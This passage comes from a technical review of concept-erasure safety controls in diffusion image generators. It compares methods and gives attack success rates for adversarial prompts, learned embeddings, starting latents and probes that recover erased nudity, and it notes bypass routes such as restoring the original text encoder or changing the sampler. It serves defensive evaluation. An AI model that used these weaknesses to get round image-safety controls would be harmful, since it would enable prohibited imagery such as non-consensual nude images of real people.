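Suppose a model has two weights, and the first is 2 above its original value while the second is unchanged, so g_r is (2, 0). Let g_e be (−3, 4). Training subtracts the gradient, so following g_e alone would push the first weight further from its original value. The dot product g_e · g_r is −6 and |g_r|² is 4, so with ω = 1 the adjusted gradient is (−3, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0), or (0, 4). The update then changes only the second weight. AEGIS starts with ω at 0, so that erasure dominates early on, and raises it towards 1 as conflicts appear.

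Li and colleagues prove that this rule doesn't stop the removal loss from falling, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and a denoiser's loss isn't convex. Their experiments give more direct support. With the distance penalty but no adjustment, UnlearnDiff succeeded 26.2 percent of the time and FID was 19.8, compared with 8.5 percent and 17.4 for the full method. Replacing the penalty with training on ordinary images made less difference, with results of 9.9 percent and 18.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from resolving conflicts between gradients, and a smaller part from avoiding the extra data.

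All the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison edited the denoiser. For nudity removal in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacks P4D, UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell had success rates of 12.1, 8.5 and 3.5 percent against AEGIS, and 45.8, 14.1 and 7.0 percent against STEREO. AEGIS also had a better FID than STEREO, at 17.4 against 18.3. The unedited model's FID was 16.7. AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the same attacks had success rates of 35.9, 26.8 and 12.7 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that concepts are more entangled in this version because it has a different text encoder and training data.

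### Making prohibited and permitted prompts look alike

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), short for Text Encoder Alignment, trains the text encoder without searching for adversarial inputs. The training makes the encoder's outputs for prohibited prompts resemble those for permitted ones, so the denoiser receives no signal to generate the prohibited content.

The training data for nudity consists of 250 pairs of prompts written by a language model. Each pair describes the same scene with and without the concept, such as a nude woman in a garden and a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from an individual token's vector which kind of prompt it came from. The encoder learns to make this impossible:

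encoder loss = λ₁ × discriminator's success in recognising prohibited prompts + λ₂ × change in the vectors of permitted prompts

The two networks train in alternation. The literature calls this kind of contest "adversarial" as well, but here it involves no adversarial prompts.

TEA aligns every token, not just the words that name the concept, because self-attention in the encoder spreads information across the prompt. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vector for "forest" carries some information about nudity. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that named the concept, 28.3 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 1.2 percent when they aligned every token.

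They also prove a bound on the remaining risk:

risk on prohibited prompts ≤ risk on permitted prompts + ½ × d

Here d is twice the largest difference between the share of prohibited prompts and the share of permitted prompts that any classifier in a suitably broad class flags. If the best classifier flags 60 percent of the prohibited prompts and 55 percent of the permitted ones, d is 0.1. Then, if permitted prompts produce the concept 1 percent of the time, prohibited ones can produce it at most 6 percent of the time.

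The bound covers only the average risk over a distribution of prompts, which Pham and colleagues call marginal safety. Even if one discriminator can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, a better classifier might.

Even so, fixed sets of adversarial prompts for nudity rarely succeeded against TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rates were 1.2 percent for MMA-Diffusion, 0 for Ring-A-Bell and 2.2 percent for P4D. AdvUnlearn was almost as robust, with an average success rate of 1.4 percent against TEA's 1.1 percent, but its CLIP score was 29.2, compared with 30.7 for TEA and 31.5 for the unedited model. TEA also had the lowest attack success rates of the methods compared in three white-box attacks, and its training took 5 seconds.

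TEA can remove several concepts at once. After it erased ten celebrities, a face recogniser identified them in fewer than 1 percent of the images meant to show them. It still identified other celebrities in 82.6 percent of their images, down from 89.8 percent.

### Redirecting the denoiser without adversarial prompts

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains without adversarial prompts, but it changes the denoiser. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that most erasure methods only redirect the link between text and image, so the model can still draw the concept if something other than that link steers generation toward it. They therefore train the model on pairs of images instead of prompts.

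Each pair contains a source image that shows the concept and an edited version that doesn't. An image-editing model makes the edited version by replacing a painter's style with a realistic rendering of the same scene, giving a celebrity a different, invented face, or adding clothing to a nude figure. The model preserves the layout and, for local edits, every pixel outside the edited area.

The developer mixes noise into the source image's latent and calculates the noise prediction that would lead the model to the counterpart:

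target = (noisy latent of the source − α × latent of the counterpart) / σ

Suppose α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, and at one position the source latent is 1.0, the counterpart is 0.4 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy latent is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. An ordinary denoiser should predict the real noise, 0.5, which leads back to the source. The target is instead (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.3. With this prediction, the sampler's estimate of the clean latent is (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3) / 0.8 = 0.4, which is the counterpart.

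VisualErase trains both the prompted and the prompt-free predictions to match this target. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the counterparts close to those of the original model. The next table shows what each part contributes to erasing Van Gogh's style. The text-free probe is a white-box test of whether the model can still produce the concept without text.

| Training | Success of text-free probe | FID | CLIP score |
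|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted prediction only | 66.0% | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Prompt-free prediction only | 2.0% | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with the preservation term | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Training the prompted prediction alone left most of the ability in place, so almost all the protection against the probe comes from the prompt-free prediction. Protection also depended on which layers were changed. When Xiang and colleagues changed only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, the probe still succeeded 46 percent of the time. Changing only the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, stopped the probe, but UnlearnDiff still succeeded in 3 of 50 cases. Changing both kinds of attention layer in full stopped both the probe and UnlearnDiff.

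Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase with the probe and six attacks that use prompts or embeddings. None recovered Van Gogh's style. For Taylor Swift, the highest success rate was 8 percent, and the researchers judged that many of the apparent successes were errors by the face recogniser. For nudity, only one attack succeeded, 0.1 percent of the time.

The nudity result depends partly on how images were judged. Xiang and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect nudity because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images, and VisualErase sometimes blurs bodies instead of clothing them. One attack was also a weak test because it produced nudity only 3.5 percent of the time on the unedited model.

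This method requires images of the concept (109 source images for nudity), so it has the same legal limits as task vectors.

### Comparing the four recent methods

This table brings together the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Arrows show the change from the unedited model.

| | S-GRACE | AEGIS | TEA | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 3.5; FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
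| Part changed | Text encoder | Denoiser | Text encoder | Denoiser |
| P4D | 14.8% | 12.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 5.6% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 12.7% | 8.5% | Tested | 0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | – | – | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Learned embedding | 59.9% | – | – | 0% |
| Text-free probe | – | – | – | 0% |
| FID | 14.1 → 15.0 | 16.7 → 17.4 | 14.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| CLIP score | 31.3 → 29.4 | 31.1 → 30.3 | 31.5 → 30.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 |
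| Training | 4 minutes | 1,000 epochs, one example at a time | 5 seconds | 14.2 minutes for a style |

Readers can't use the columns to rank the methods, because the four teams used different tests. All four included AdvUnlearn as a baseline, but its failure rate for nudity on Ring-A-Bell was 0 percent in Xiang and colleagues' test, 0.9 percent in Farashah and colleagues', 16.9 percent in Yin and colleagues' and 59.9 percent in Li and colleagues'. The highest figure comes from a version of AdvUnlearn that edited the denoiser. The others probably differ because the teams used different prompts and judged the images differently. For instance, TEA's rates for P4D and Ring-A-Bell come from fixed collections of prompts, and Farashah and colleagues counted an image as nude only when NudeNet's confidence was at least 60 percent, while Yin and colleagues used a threshold of 45 percent.

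The quality scores aren't comparable either. Farashah and colleagues give no FID for the unedited model, so they probably calculated FID against that model's images instead of photographs. Xiang and colleagues used a version of CLIP that generally gives lower scores than the one Yin and colleagues used. Xiang and colleagues also timed training only for removing a style, and removing nudity took five times as many updates.

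### Inputs that bypass the text encoder

A method that trains only the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged. Such a method may be enough for a hosted service that accepts only text, but anyone with a downloaded model can restore the original encoder. TEA's bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes every input passes through the edited encoder. Uploaded images may be a gap even on a hosted service, since they can reach the denoiser without passing through the text encoder.

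The text-free probe measures what remains in the denoiser. These are Xiang and colleagues' results for five methods:

| Method | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff | Van Gogh, text-free probe | Nudity, UnlearnDiff | Nudity, text-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 76.0% | 39.8% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32.0% | 60.0% | 5.6% | 39.0% |
| RECE | 64.0% | 72.0% | 2.1% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.0% | 68.0% | 0.7% | 44.9% |
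| STEREO | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn nearly eliminated the text-based attack but gave almost no protection against the probe, as expected of a method that hardens the text encoder. STEREO edits the denoiser, but for nudity it did no better against the probe. Editing the denoiser is therefore not enough if the training uses only text inputs.

A test by another team would be stronger evidence, because Xiang and several of his colleagues also developed the probe, and VisualErase trains the same prediction that the probe examines. The probe needs white-box access, so a poor result matters mainly for released models, where people may be able to recover the concept.

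### Newer transformer-based generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. The most direct evidence on newer designs comes from TEA, which Farashah and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Like FLUX, this model is a transformer that learns the direction from noise to image. Training all its text encoders reduced the average success rate of three sets of adversarial prompts from 42.8 to 7.5 percent, while SAFREE and DES (another method that trains the encoder) both left it at about 25 percent. However, TEA had a lower CLIP score, 31.1, compared with 31.9 for SAFREE, 32.1 for DES and 32.3 for the unedited model.

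The encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also reduced attack success on FLUX.1-dev without further training. Such transfer works only between generators that use the same encoders, and the protection may be weaker on the new model. When Yin and colleagues moved S-GRACE's encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three related models, UnlearnDiff's success rate rose from 12.7 percent to between 22.7 and 44.0 percent. Their test on SDXL, which has two text encoders, is less informative because they trained only one of the encoders and used ordinary I2P prompts. On those prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 11.3 to 5.4 percent.

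AEGIS and VisualErase would need some adaptation. VisualErase's target should carry over in principle, because the direction from a noisy latent to a chosen image is as easy to calculate as the noise. But both methods use the prompt-free prediction, which a guidance-distilled model such as FLUX.2-dev doesn't produce separately. The developer might be able to edit the model before distilling it, but would then have to check that the distilled version was still robust.

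An earlier method, EraseAnything, fine-tunes the attention layers inside transformers of this type. Farashah and colleagues object that this ties the method to a particular generator, whereas TEA can transfer between generators.

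## Testing whether a control holds

A failure rate means little without the conditions of the test, as shown by the widely differing results for AdvUnlearn on Ring-A-Bell prompts. A company should set those conditions before it sees any results, so that it can't keep adjusting the test until the control passes.

### The policy and the attacker's access

Suppose a company has edited a model to stop it from generating nudity. To test the edit, the company first has to turn "no nudity" into a question that someone can answer by looking at a picture, such as whether genitals or nipples are visible, and decide how to treat statues and medical drawings. It also has to set a maximum success rate for attacks, such as fewer than 1 in 1,000 adversarial attempts.

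What to test depends on the attacker's access. If the company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only typed requests, testers can use the same interface as everyone else. If users can upload pictures for editing, the test also needs adversarial pictures. If the company plans to release the weights, testers need them too, and they should try to bring the erased concept back by further training. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, test this last case by retraining the edited model slightly and measuring how easily the erasure can be reversed.

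### Choosing the inputs

The test should include prompts that plainly ask for nudity, because if a control fails on those, attackers don't need adversarial prompts to bypass it. It should also include adversarial prompts, and benign prompts to measure over-refusal.

The toxicity of a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether the resulting image will be unsafe. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from four collections of prompts, and three experts labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror. A text classifier rated all 500 prompts from the forum 4chan as highly toxic, but 23 percent of the resulting images were unsafe, probably because many of the prompts expressed opinions and gave the model little to draw. The classifier rated only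 1.5 percent of the I2P prompts as highly toxic, but 41 percent of the resulting images were unsafe.

Testers should therefore choose prompts by what the unprotected model generates from them. However, using the same images to choose the prompts and to measure the unprotected model can exaggerate a control's benefit. Suppose 100 prompts each have a 50 percent chance of producing nudity. If testers generate one image from each and keep the 50 or so prompts that produced nudity, the unprotected model appears to fail every time. With new starting noise, only about half of those prompts would produce nudity again, even without a safeguard. The comparison is fair only if testers measure the unprotected model again on new images from the prompts they kept.

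Chen and colleagues summarise a control's effect as the erasure proportion:

erasure proportion = (unsafe images before − unsafe images after) / unsafe images before

A drop from 800 unsafe images to 80 and a drop from 10 to 1 are both 90 percent reductions, so a report should also state the rate of unsafe images that remains. For nudity, Chen and colleagues calculate the percentage reduction separately for exposed genitals and for other exposed body parts, then subtract the second from the first. If a control removes 95 percent of exposed genitals and 60 percent of the rest, the difference is 35 percentage points. A difference near zero suggests that the control suppresses bare skin in general.

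### Letting the tester know the defence

An attacker may learn how a control works from a paper, a leaked document or trial and error. Testers should have the same knowledge from the start.

Yin and colleagues found that Receler withstood nearly all the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity but did much worse against UnlearnDiff, which uses the edited model's own weights. A company that ran only the Ring-A-Bell test could have concluded that Receler almost completely removed the model's ability to generate nudity.

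Testers who know how a defence works concentrate on whatever it depends on, such as the gate in a prompt check or the classifier in a repair method. They should count an attempt as successful only if it gets past every part of the system and yields a prohibited image. They should show that the attack works on the unprotected model, since an attack that fails there provides no evidence about the defence. A good attack can fail because the testers ran out of time or ideas, so their report should state how much time and computing power they had.

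### Counting tries

Testers sometimes run a few hundred adversarial prompts, see no failures and conclude that the control is secure. If the true failure rate per try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

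A control that goes 300 tries without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1 percent. When there are no failures, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. The company in the example would need about 3,000 tries without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. A single failure in 300 tries raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6 percent.

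A low rate per try can still give an attacker good odds. With a 2 percent chance each time and 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

This calculation depends on how the 2 percent of failures are spread across prompts. If the control fails 2 percent of the time on every prompt, depending on the starting noise, an attacker who repeats one prompt 50 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the control instead always fails on 2 percent of prompts and never on the others, repeating one prompt doesn't help, but trying 50 random prompts still gives a 64 percent chance. Testers can tell these cases apart by generating several images from each prompt and recording the results separately for each one.

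Testers should fix the number of tries in advance and report both the attack's success rate per try and its chance of succeeding at least once within that number. Otherwise, readers may compare a rate based on the best of ten images with one based on a single image. For white-box attacks, testers should also report the computation used separately, because these attacks may run the model many times before producing the one image that testers judge.

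### Checking the judge

Someone or something has to decide which images violate the policy. Automated judges make large tests affordable, but their mistakes can be more common than the failures they are supposed to count. The rate a judge reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of permitted images. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the judge flags 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.8 percent of images, and most of those are permitted. Testers who know both error rates can calculate the true rate. Missed violations also weaken a result of no failures. With this judge, the 1 percent upper limit on the failure rate from 300 tries with no detected failures rises to about 1.25 percent.

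To find the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of both the images it passed and those it flagged. Checking only the flagged images would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. The sample should come from the protected model, because a safeguard can make the model produce blurred or half-covered figures that are unlike any images the judge has processed before.

Chen and colleagues used their human labels to compare four automated judges: NudeNet, CLIP, a classifier called MHSC that needs its own training data, and a model that answers questions about pictures. They chose the question-answering model because it was accurate and testers can change what it looks for by changing the question. They found it more sensitive than MHSC. People and models disagreed about abstract, artistic or poorly drawn pictures. Human labels need checking too, since Chen and colleagues found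 so many inconsistencies in I2P's existing annotations that they relabelled the images.

No lawful version of this test exists for sexual images of children, because a successful attempt would create the prohibited material. Testers can use a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did, but then they have to argue that the control works the same way on both.

### Reporting uncertainty

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to repeat the test with new starting noise. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) includes five such repeats for sexual and violent content, and the standard deviation was below 3 percent for every method and measure. For ESD, 34.4 percent of images contained the target, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

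Such a small spread shows that the result hardly depends on the noise. It doesn't measure how much the rate would change with other prompts, another attack or another judge, which is usually the larger uncertainty.

Images from the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less evidence than the same number of independent tries. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of images per prompt and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the 300 clean tries were 10 images from each of 30 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 5.5, so the 300 images are equivalent to about 55 independent tries, and the highest plausible failure rate is over 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

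### M-ErasureBench

Most tests of concept erasure use only text as input. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds two other kinds of input that people already use for legitimate purposes. One is a learned embedding, a vector computed from pictures of something so that a user can include it in prompts as if it were a word. The other is a noisy starting latent, which image-editing programs obtain from a picture by running the denoising process backwards. The model can then rebuild the picture from this latent, perhaps with changes.

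The researchers tested ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using each to erase ten everyday things such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. They then used an object detector, GroundingDINO, to check the images for the erased object. In the white-box tests of the added inputs, they computed each input with the edited model. In the black-box tests, they used the original model instead, as an attacker could if the edited model's weights were secret. The table gives the share of images in which the object reappeared.

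| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Black-box | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | Black-box | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | White-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting latent, empty prompt | Black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting latent, empty prompt | White-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

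Without erasure, the object appeared in 96.1 percent of images from ordinary prompts and 95.0 percent from adversarial ones, so the adversarial prompts worked on the unprotected model. Receler was the only one of the three methods trained against adversarial inputs, and the adversarial prompts produced the object no more often than ordinary prompts did with Receler applied. But these were Ring-A-Bell prompts, which in Yin and colleagues' tests had also made Receler look safer than it was.

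Learned embeddings were far more effective with white-box access. A stronger black-box version narrowed the gap, raising the rate to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE, but it made little difference for Receler. A hosted service can exclude learned embeddings by accepting only typed text. Starting latents are harder to exclude because any service that edits uploaded pictures may create them itself.

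The rates above 90 percent for starting latents were measured with an empty prompt. When the prompt named the erased object, the white-box rate was lower, though still above 50 percent. This fits the design of these methods, which were built to suppress that name as an input.

The white-box result for starting latents is also weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than it seems. The test runs the edited model backwards on a picture and then forwards again, with an empty prompt both times. The two runs nearly cancel out, so the model should return roughly the picture it was given, whatever it has learned about the object. This would explain why three quite different methods had almost identical rates. To check, researchers could run the same test on a model that was never trained on pictures of the object.

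In the black-box version, the original model prepares the latent and the edited model rebuilds the picture from it, which better tests how much the edit changed. UCE made almost no difference. It changes how the model responds to particular text vectors, and those vectors are absent when the prompt is empty.

This is a minor problem if users can only get back the prohibited picture they uploaded, but a serious one if they can use the latent to put a real person's face on a naked body. M-ErasureBench doesn't measure how well such changes work. Its targets are also ordinary objects, so its rates may not carry over to nudity or violence.

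The results with ordinary prompts don't establish whether UCE or Receler is better, although the gap under adversarial prompts is much larger. Receler's average rate was 3.5 points better with ordinary prompts, but both methods' rates varied widely between objects. UCE's ranged from 3.3 percent for birds to 44.0 percent for automobiles, and Receler's from 2.0 percent for dogs to 50.7 percent for automobiles. The gap between the averages would be barely statistically significant if the 1,500 images behind each one were independent. But a company that wants to erase something else needs to know how the methods would compare on new objects, and only ten objects were tested. Treating the ten differences as a random sample gives a 95 percent interval from about 4 points in UCE's favour to 11 points in Receler's.

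### IRECE

Weng and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. IRECE, short for Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure, intervenes once, about a fifth of the way through denoising. It uses the cross-attention layers to find the positions in the latent that respond to the name of the erased object, adds up the maps from all the layers, and replaces the latent with fresh noise wherever the total reaches a threshold:

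new latent = (1 − M) × latent + M × fresh noise

M is 1 at positions where the total is at least 0.4 and 0 elsewhere. Positions where M is 1 lose their original content, and the rest stay unchanged. The edited model then fills the gap. It tends not to draw the erased object, so it usually draws something else there or extends the background.

In the white-box test with starting latents and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE. These falls of 40.5 to 57.8 points are all larger than the gain of "up to 40%" reported in the paper's abstract. In the sample images, airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks mostly vanished, while cats, dogs, frogs, horses and automobiles turned into something else. The rest of each picture changed little.

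These are large gains, but the object still reappeared in a third to a half of the images. The white-box setting is also an odd one for this defence, since IRECE protects only a service that controls its own sampler. In Weng and colleagues' main description, the attention maps come from the original model, so the service would have to keep that model too, although their step-by-step algorithm uses the edited model's maps in the white-box test. The method also needs the name of each concept to look for. The latents in the test came from standard image inversion and were not designed to hide the object from the attention maps, which an informed tester would try next.

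### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes avoidance, which steers a model away from a concept, from destruction, which degrades the concept itself. The two can look the same in an ordinary test.

Bayes' theorem makes the difference precise. For a given prompt:

odds that the image shows the concept = odds without a prompt × strength of the prompt

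A prompt's strength is how many times more likely the prompt is to fit an image with the concept than one without it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's prompt-free images show a church, which is odds of 1 to 999, and the word "church" has a strength of 9,000. Prompting with the word raises the odds to about 9 to 1, so 90 percent of the images show a church. An avoidance edit might reduce the word's strength to 1, so that 0.1 percent of the prompted images show a church. A destruction edit might keep the strength at 9,000 but cut the prompt-free rate to 1 in 10 million, so that 0.09 percent of the prompted images show one.

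A test with the word "church" would find almost no difference between the two edited models. If an attacker then finds another input with a strength of 9,000, the first model draws churches 90 percent of the time again, while the second stays at 0.09 percent. This is why the researchers supplied other kinds of input. They call each test a probe:

- **Learned embeddings and adversarial prompts.** The tester searches for text input that brings the concept back. Success shows that suppression depended on the original wording, although an embedding computed from pictures may also carry some information about the concept into the model.
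- **A picture with a hole.** The tester supplies a picture of the concept with part of it masked, and the edited model fills in the gap. If it restores the missing part, it can still draw the concept when the surroundings suggest it.
- **A partly finished picture.** The original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model completes the rest. If the concept appears, the edited model can still develop it once the original has set the composition.
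- **Extra noise.** The tester uses the ordinary prompt but adds random noise during denoising. If the concept returns, the edit has only moved the usual path away from it, and small disturbances can lead back.
- **A gradually stronger edit.** The tester enters the concept's name at increasing strengths of the edit and watches what replaces it. A consistent, similar replacement suggests destruction, and varied, unrelated images suggest avoidance, but the researchers acknowledge that this sign can mislead.

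The researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied these probes. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The researchers used an image classifier to check whether the concept was present.

| Method | Name only | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiff | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise |
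|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

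When the prompt named the concept, all seven models produced it less than 5 percent of the time. UCE and both versions of ESD failed every other probe, as expected of controls that work by avoidance. RECE resisted UnlearnDiff well but not learned embeddings or partly finished pictures. STEREO resisted nearly every probe until the original model had done a fifth of the work on the picture, when the rate at which STEREO produced the concept rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent.

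Methods that resisted the probes were worse at generating other subjects. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0 percent of UCE's images, 60.4 percent of those from task vectors, 52.8 percent of STEREO's and 52.2 percent of those from gradient ascent. STEREO's poorer image generation overall explains only a little of its resistance. If UCE's 71.2 percent rate with learned embeddings fell in proportion to the drop in accuracy on unrelated concepts from UCE to STEREO, it would still be about 50 percent, far above STEREO's 6.3.

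The probe with masked pictures is harder to interpret because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the parts that showed the concept from the start. It recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the pictures completed by the edited models, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. CLIP similarity inside the mask is a better measure, and it was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO. By this measure, task vectors were only slightly better than UCE, even though they had resisted learned embeddings almost as well as STEREO. The model edited with task vectors could still complete a recognisable Van Gogh painting.

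Some of the extra-noise probe's gain over the ordinary prompt comes from having more tries, because the researchers ran the probe several times and kept the image closest to the concept. Still, it sometimes recovered a church when both searches for adversarial text had failed, and it needed neither training nor access to gradients. In a smaller comparison, even a standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step gave rates of 13 to 20 percent for UCE and the two versions of ESD. A company that tests its model with one sampler and releases the weights can't assume that the result will hold with another.

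According to its abstract, the NeurIPS 2025 version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* keeps the distinction but defines destruction more narrowly, as lowering the likelihood of generating the concept without a prompt. This version also adds a probe in which a classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, nudges each denoising step towards it. The study generated more than 100,000 images in all and concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance, according to the project's web page.

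A third-party summary on the site Papernotes covers the conference version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Its figures for learned embeddings, UnlearnDiff and unrelated concepts match the preprint's. It also reports that the new classifier probe recovered the concept in 45.6 percent of UCE's images, and in 75.6 percent when combined with extra noise. The summary gives rates of 5.8 and 20.3 percent for STEREO, and 3.7 and 4.1 percent for gradient ascent. Some of the recovered content may come from the classifier, which has itself learned what the concept looks like, but the low rates for gradient ascent suggest that not all of it does.

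These experiments cover objects and painters' styles in a model from 2022, but not abstract targets such as violence, for which it's less clear what destroying the concept would mean. Avoidance may be enough for a hosted service that accepts only text and can catch some failures with an image check. A company that releases its model's weights has more reason to require signs that the concept was destroyed, because people can then supply any input and change the sampler.

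### Certified guarantees

All these rates come from tests on inputs that someone chose. A certificate would be a mathematical proof that a particular system keeps the chance of a prohibited image below a stated limit for every input in a stated set. None of the results for ESD, UCE, Receler and STEREO is such a proof.

Two results provide partial evidence that a control holds. Farashah and colleagues' bound for TEA limits only the average risk over a distribution of prompts, and the digit experiment by Pham and colleagues covered only a grid of inputs to a tiny model.

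For classifiers, a technique called randomised smoothing does provide certificates, and a company could in principle apply it to a gate that reads prompt embeddings. The gate classifies many copies of an embedding with random noise added and goes with the majority. If it flags at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half, its decision can't change for any embedding within this distance of the original:

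certified distance = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a share p of a standard normal distribution lies below z(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z(p) is about 2.33 and the certified distance is about 1.16. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

This would guarantee that small changes to one flagged prompt's embedding can't get the prompt past the gate. It would not cover a distant embedding that leads to the same image, or protect the generator if an attacker could reach it without passing the gate.

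Certifying the generator itself is harder. Its output depends on random starting noise as well as the prompt, so a useful certificate would have to limit the probability of an unwanted image rather than guarantee that it can never occur. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* sketches a proof that if an edited model keeps any trace of a concept in some region of its latents, and the sampler adds noise at each step, the chance of producing the concept is greater than zero. The argument doesn't show how large that chance is, and it could be one in a trillion.

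A proof also needs a mathematical definition of a prohibited image, and for nudity or violence the only practical definition is a classifier's output. The proof would then rule out only images that the classifier flags, so the model could still produce a prohibited image that fools the classifier.

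## Measuring the cost to image quality and legitimate requests

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how the control affects image quality and legitimate requests, because a model that drew only black squares would withstand every attack. Suppose a company has removed nudity from its model and a user asks for a swimmer in a green cap beside a yellow kayak. Image quality may suffer, so that the swimmer has three arms. The model may follow the prompt less closely and draw a flawless picture with a yellow cap. It may lose related but permitted content, such as the ability to draw swimmers, because they resemble what the company removed. Or a prompt check may refuse the request, which is called over-refusal. A control can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measurement.

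### What FID and the CLIP score miss

Most papers on concept erasure check for side effects with FID and the CLIP score on COCO captions, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* still did so in 2026. Both measures pool thousands of images, so severe damage to a small group of them can go undetected.

Suppose a test has 30,000 captions, 300 of them about dogs, and the average CLIP score is 31 for every subject. An edit then ruins the model's images of dogs, lowering their average to 20, and leaves everything else unchanged. The overall average falls by only 0.01 × 11 = 0.11, to 30.89, which would look like no loss.

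The damage can be even harder to see in FID, because part of FID is the squared distance between average features. If the features of the 300 ruined pictures, 1 percent of the total, all shift 20 units in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.2 and the squared distance is 0.04. If every picture shifted that way, the squared distance would be 400. The other part of FID compares the spread of the features, and it also mixes the ruined pictures with the other 99 percent.

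In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased five kinds of everyday object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether the model could still draw five others. With an older method called CA, FID rose only from 16.1 to 16.6 and the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 25.8. But the share of images in which a classifier ranked the requested object among its top five guesses fell from 97.6 to 66.5 percent.

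Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, object to FID for another reason. Its image-recognition network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so it is poorly suited to assessing images from prompts unlike COCO's. They instead use CMMD, which compares sets of images by their CLIP features. These features are better, but CMMD still combines all the images into one score. They also cut the test from 30,000 captions to 1,000 to save computation, which leaves only about ten pictures of a subject that appears in 1 percent of captions.

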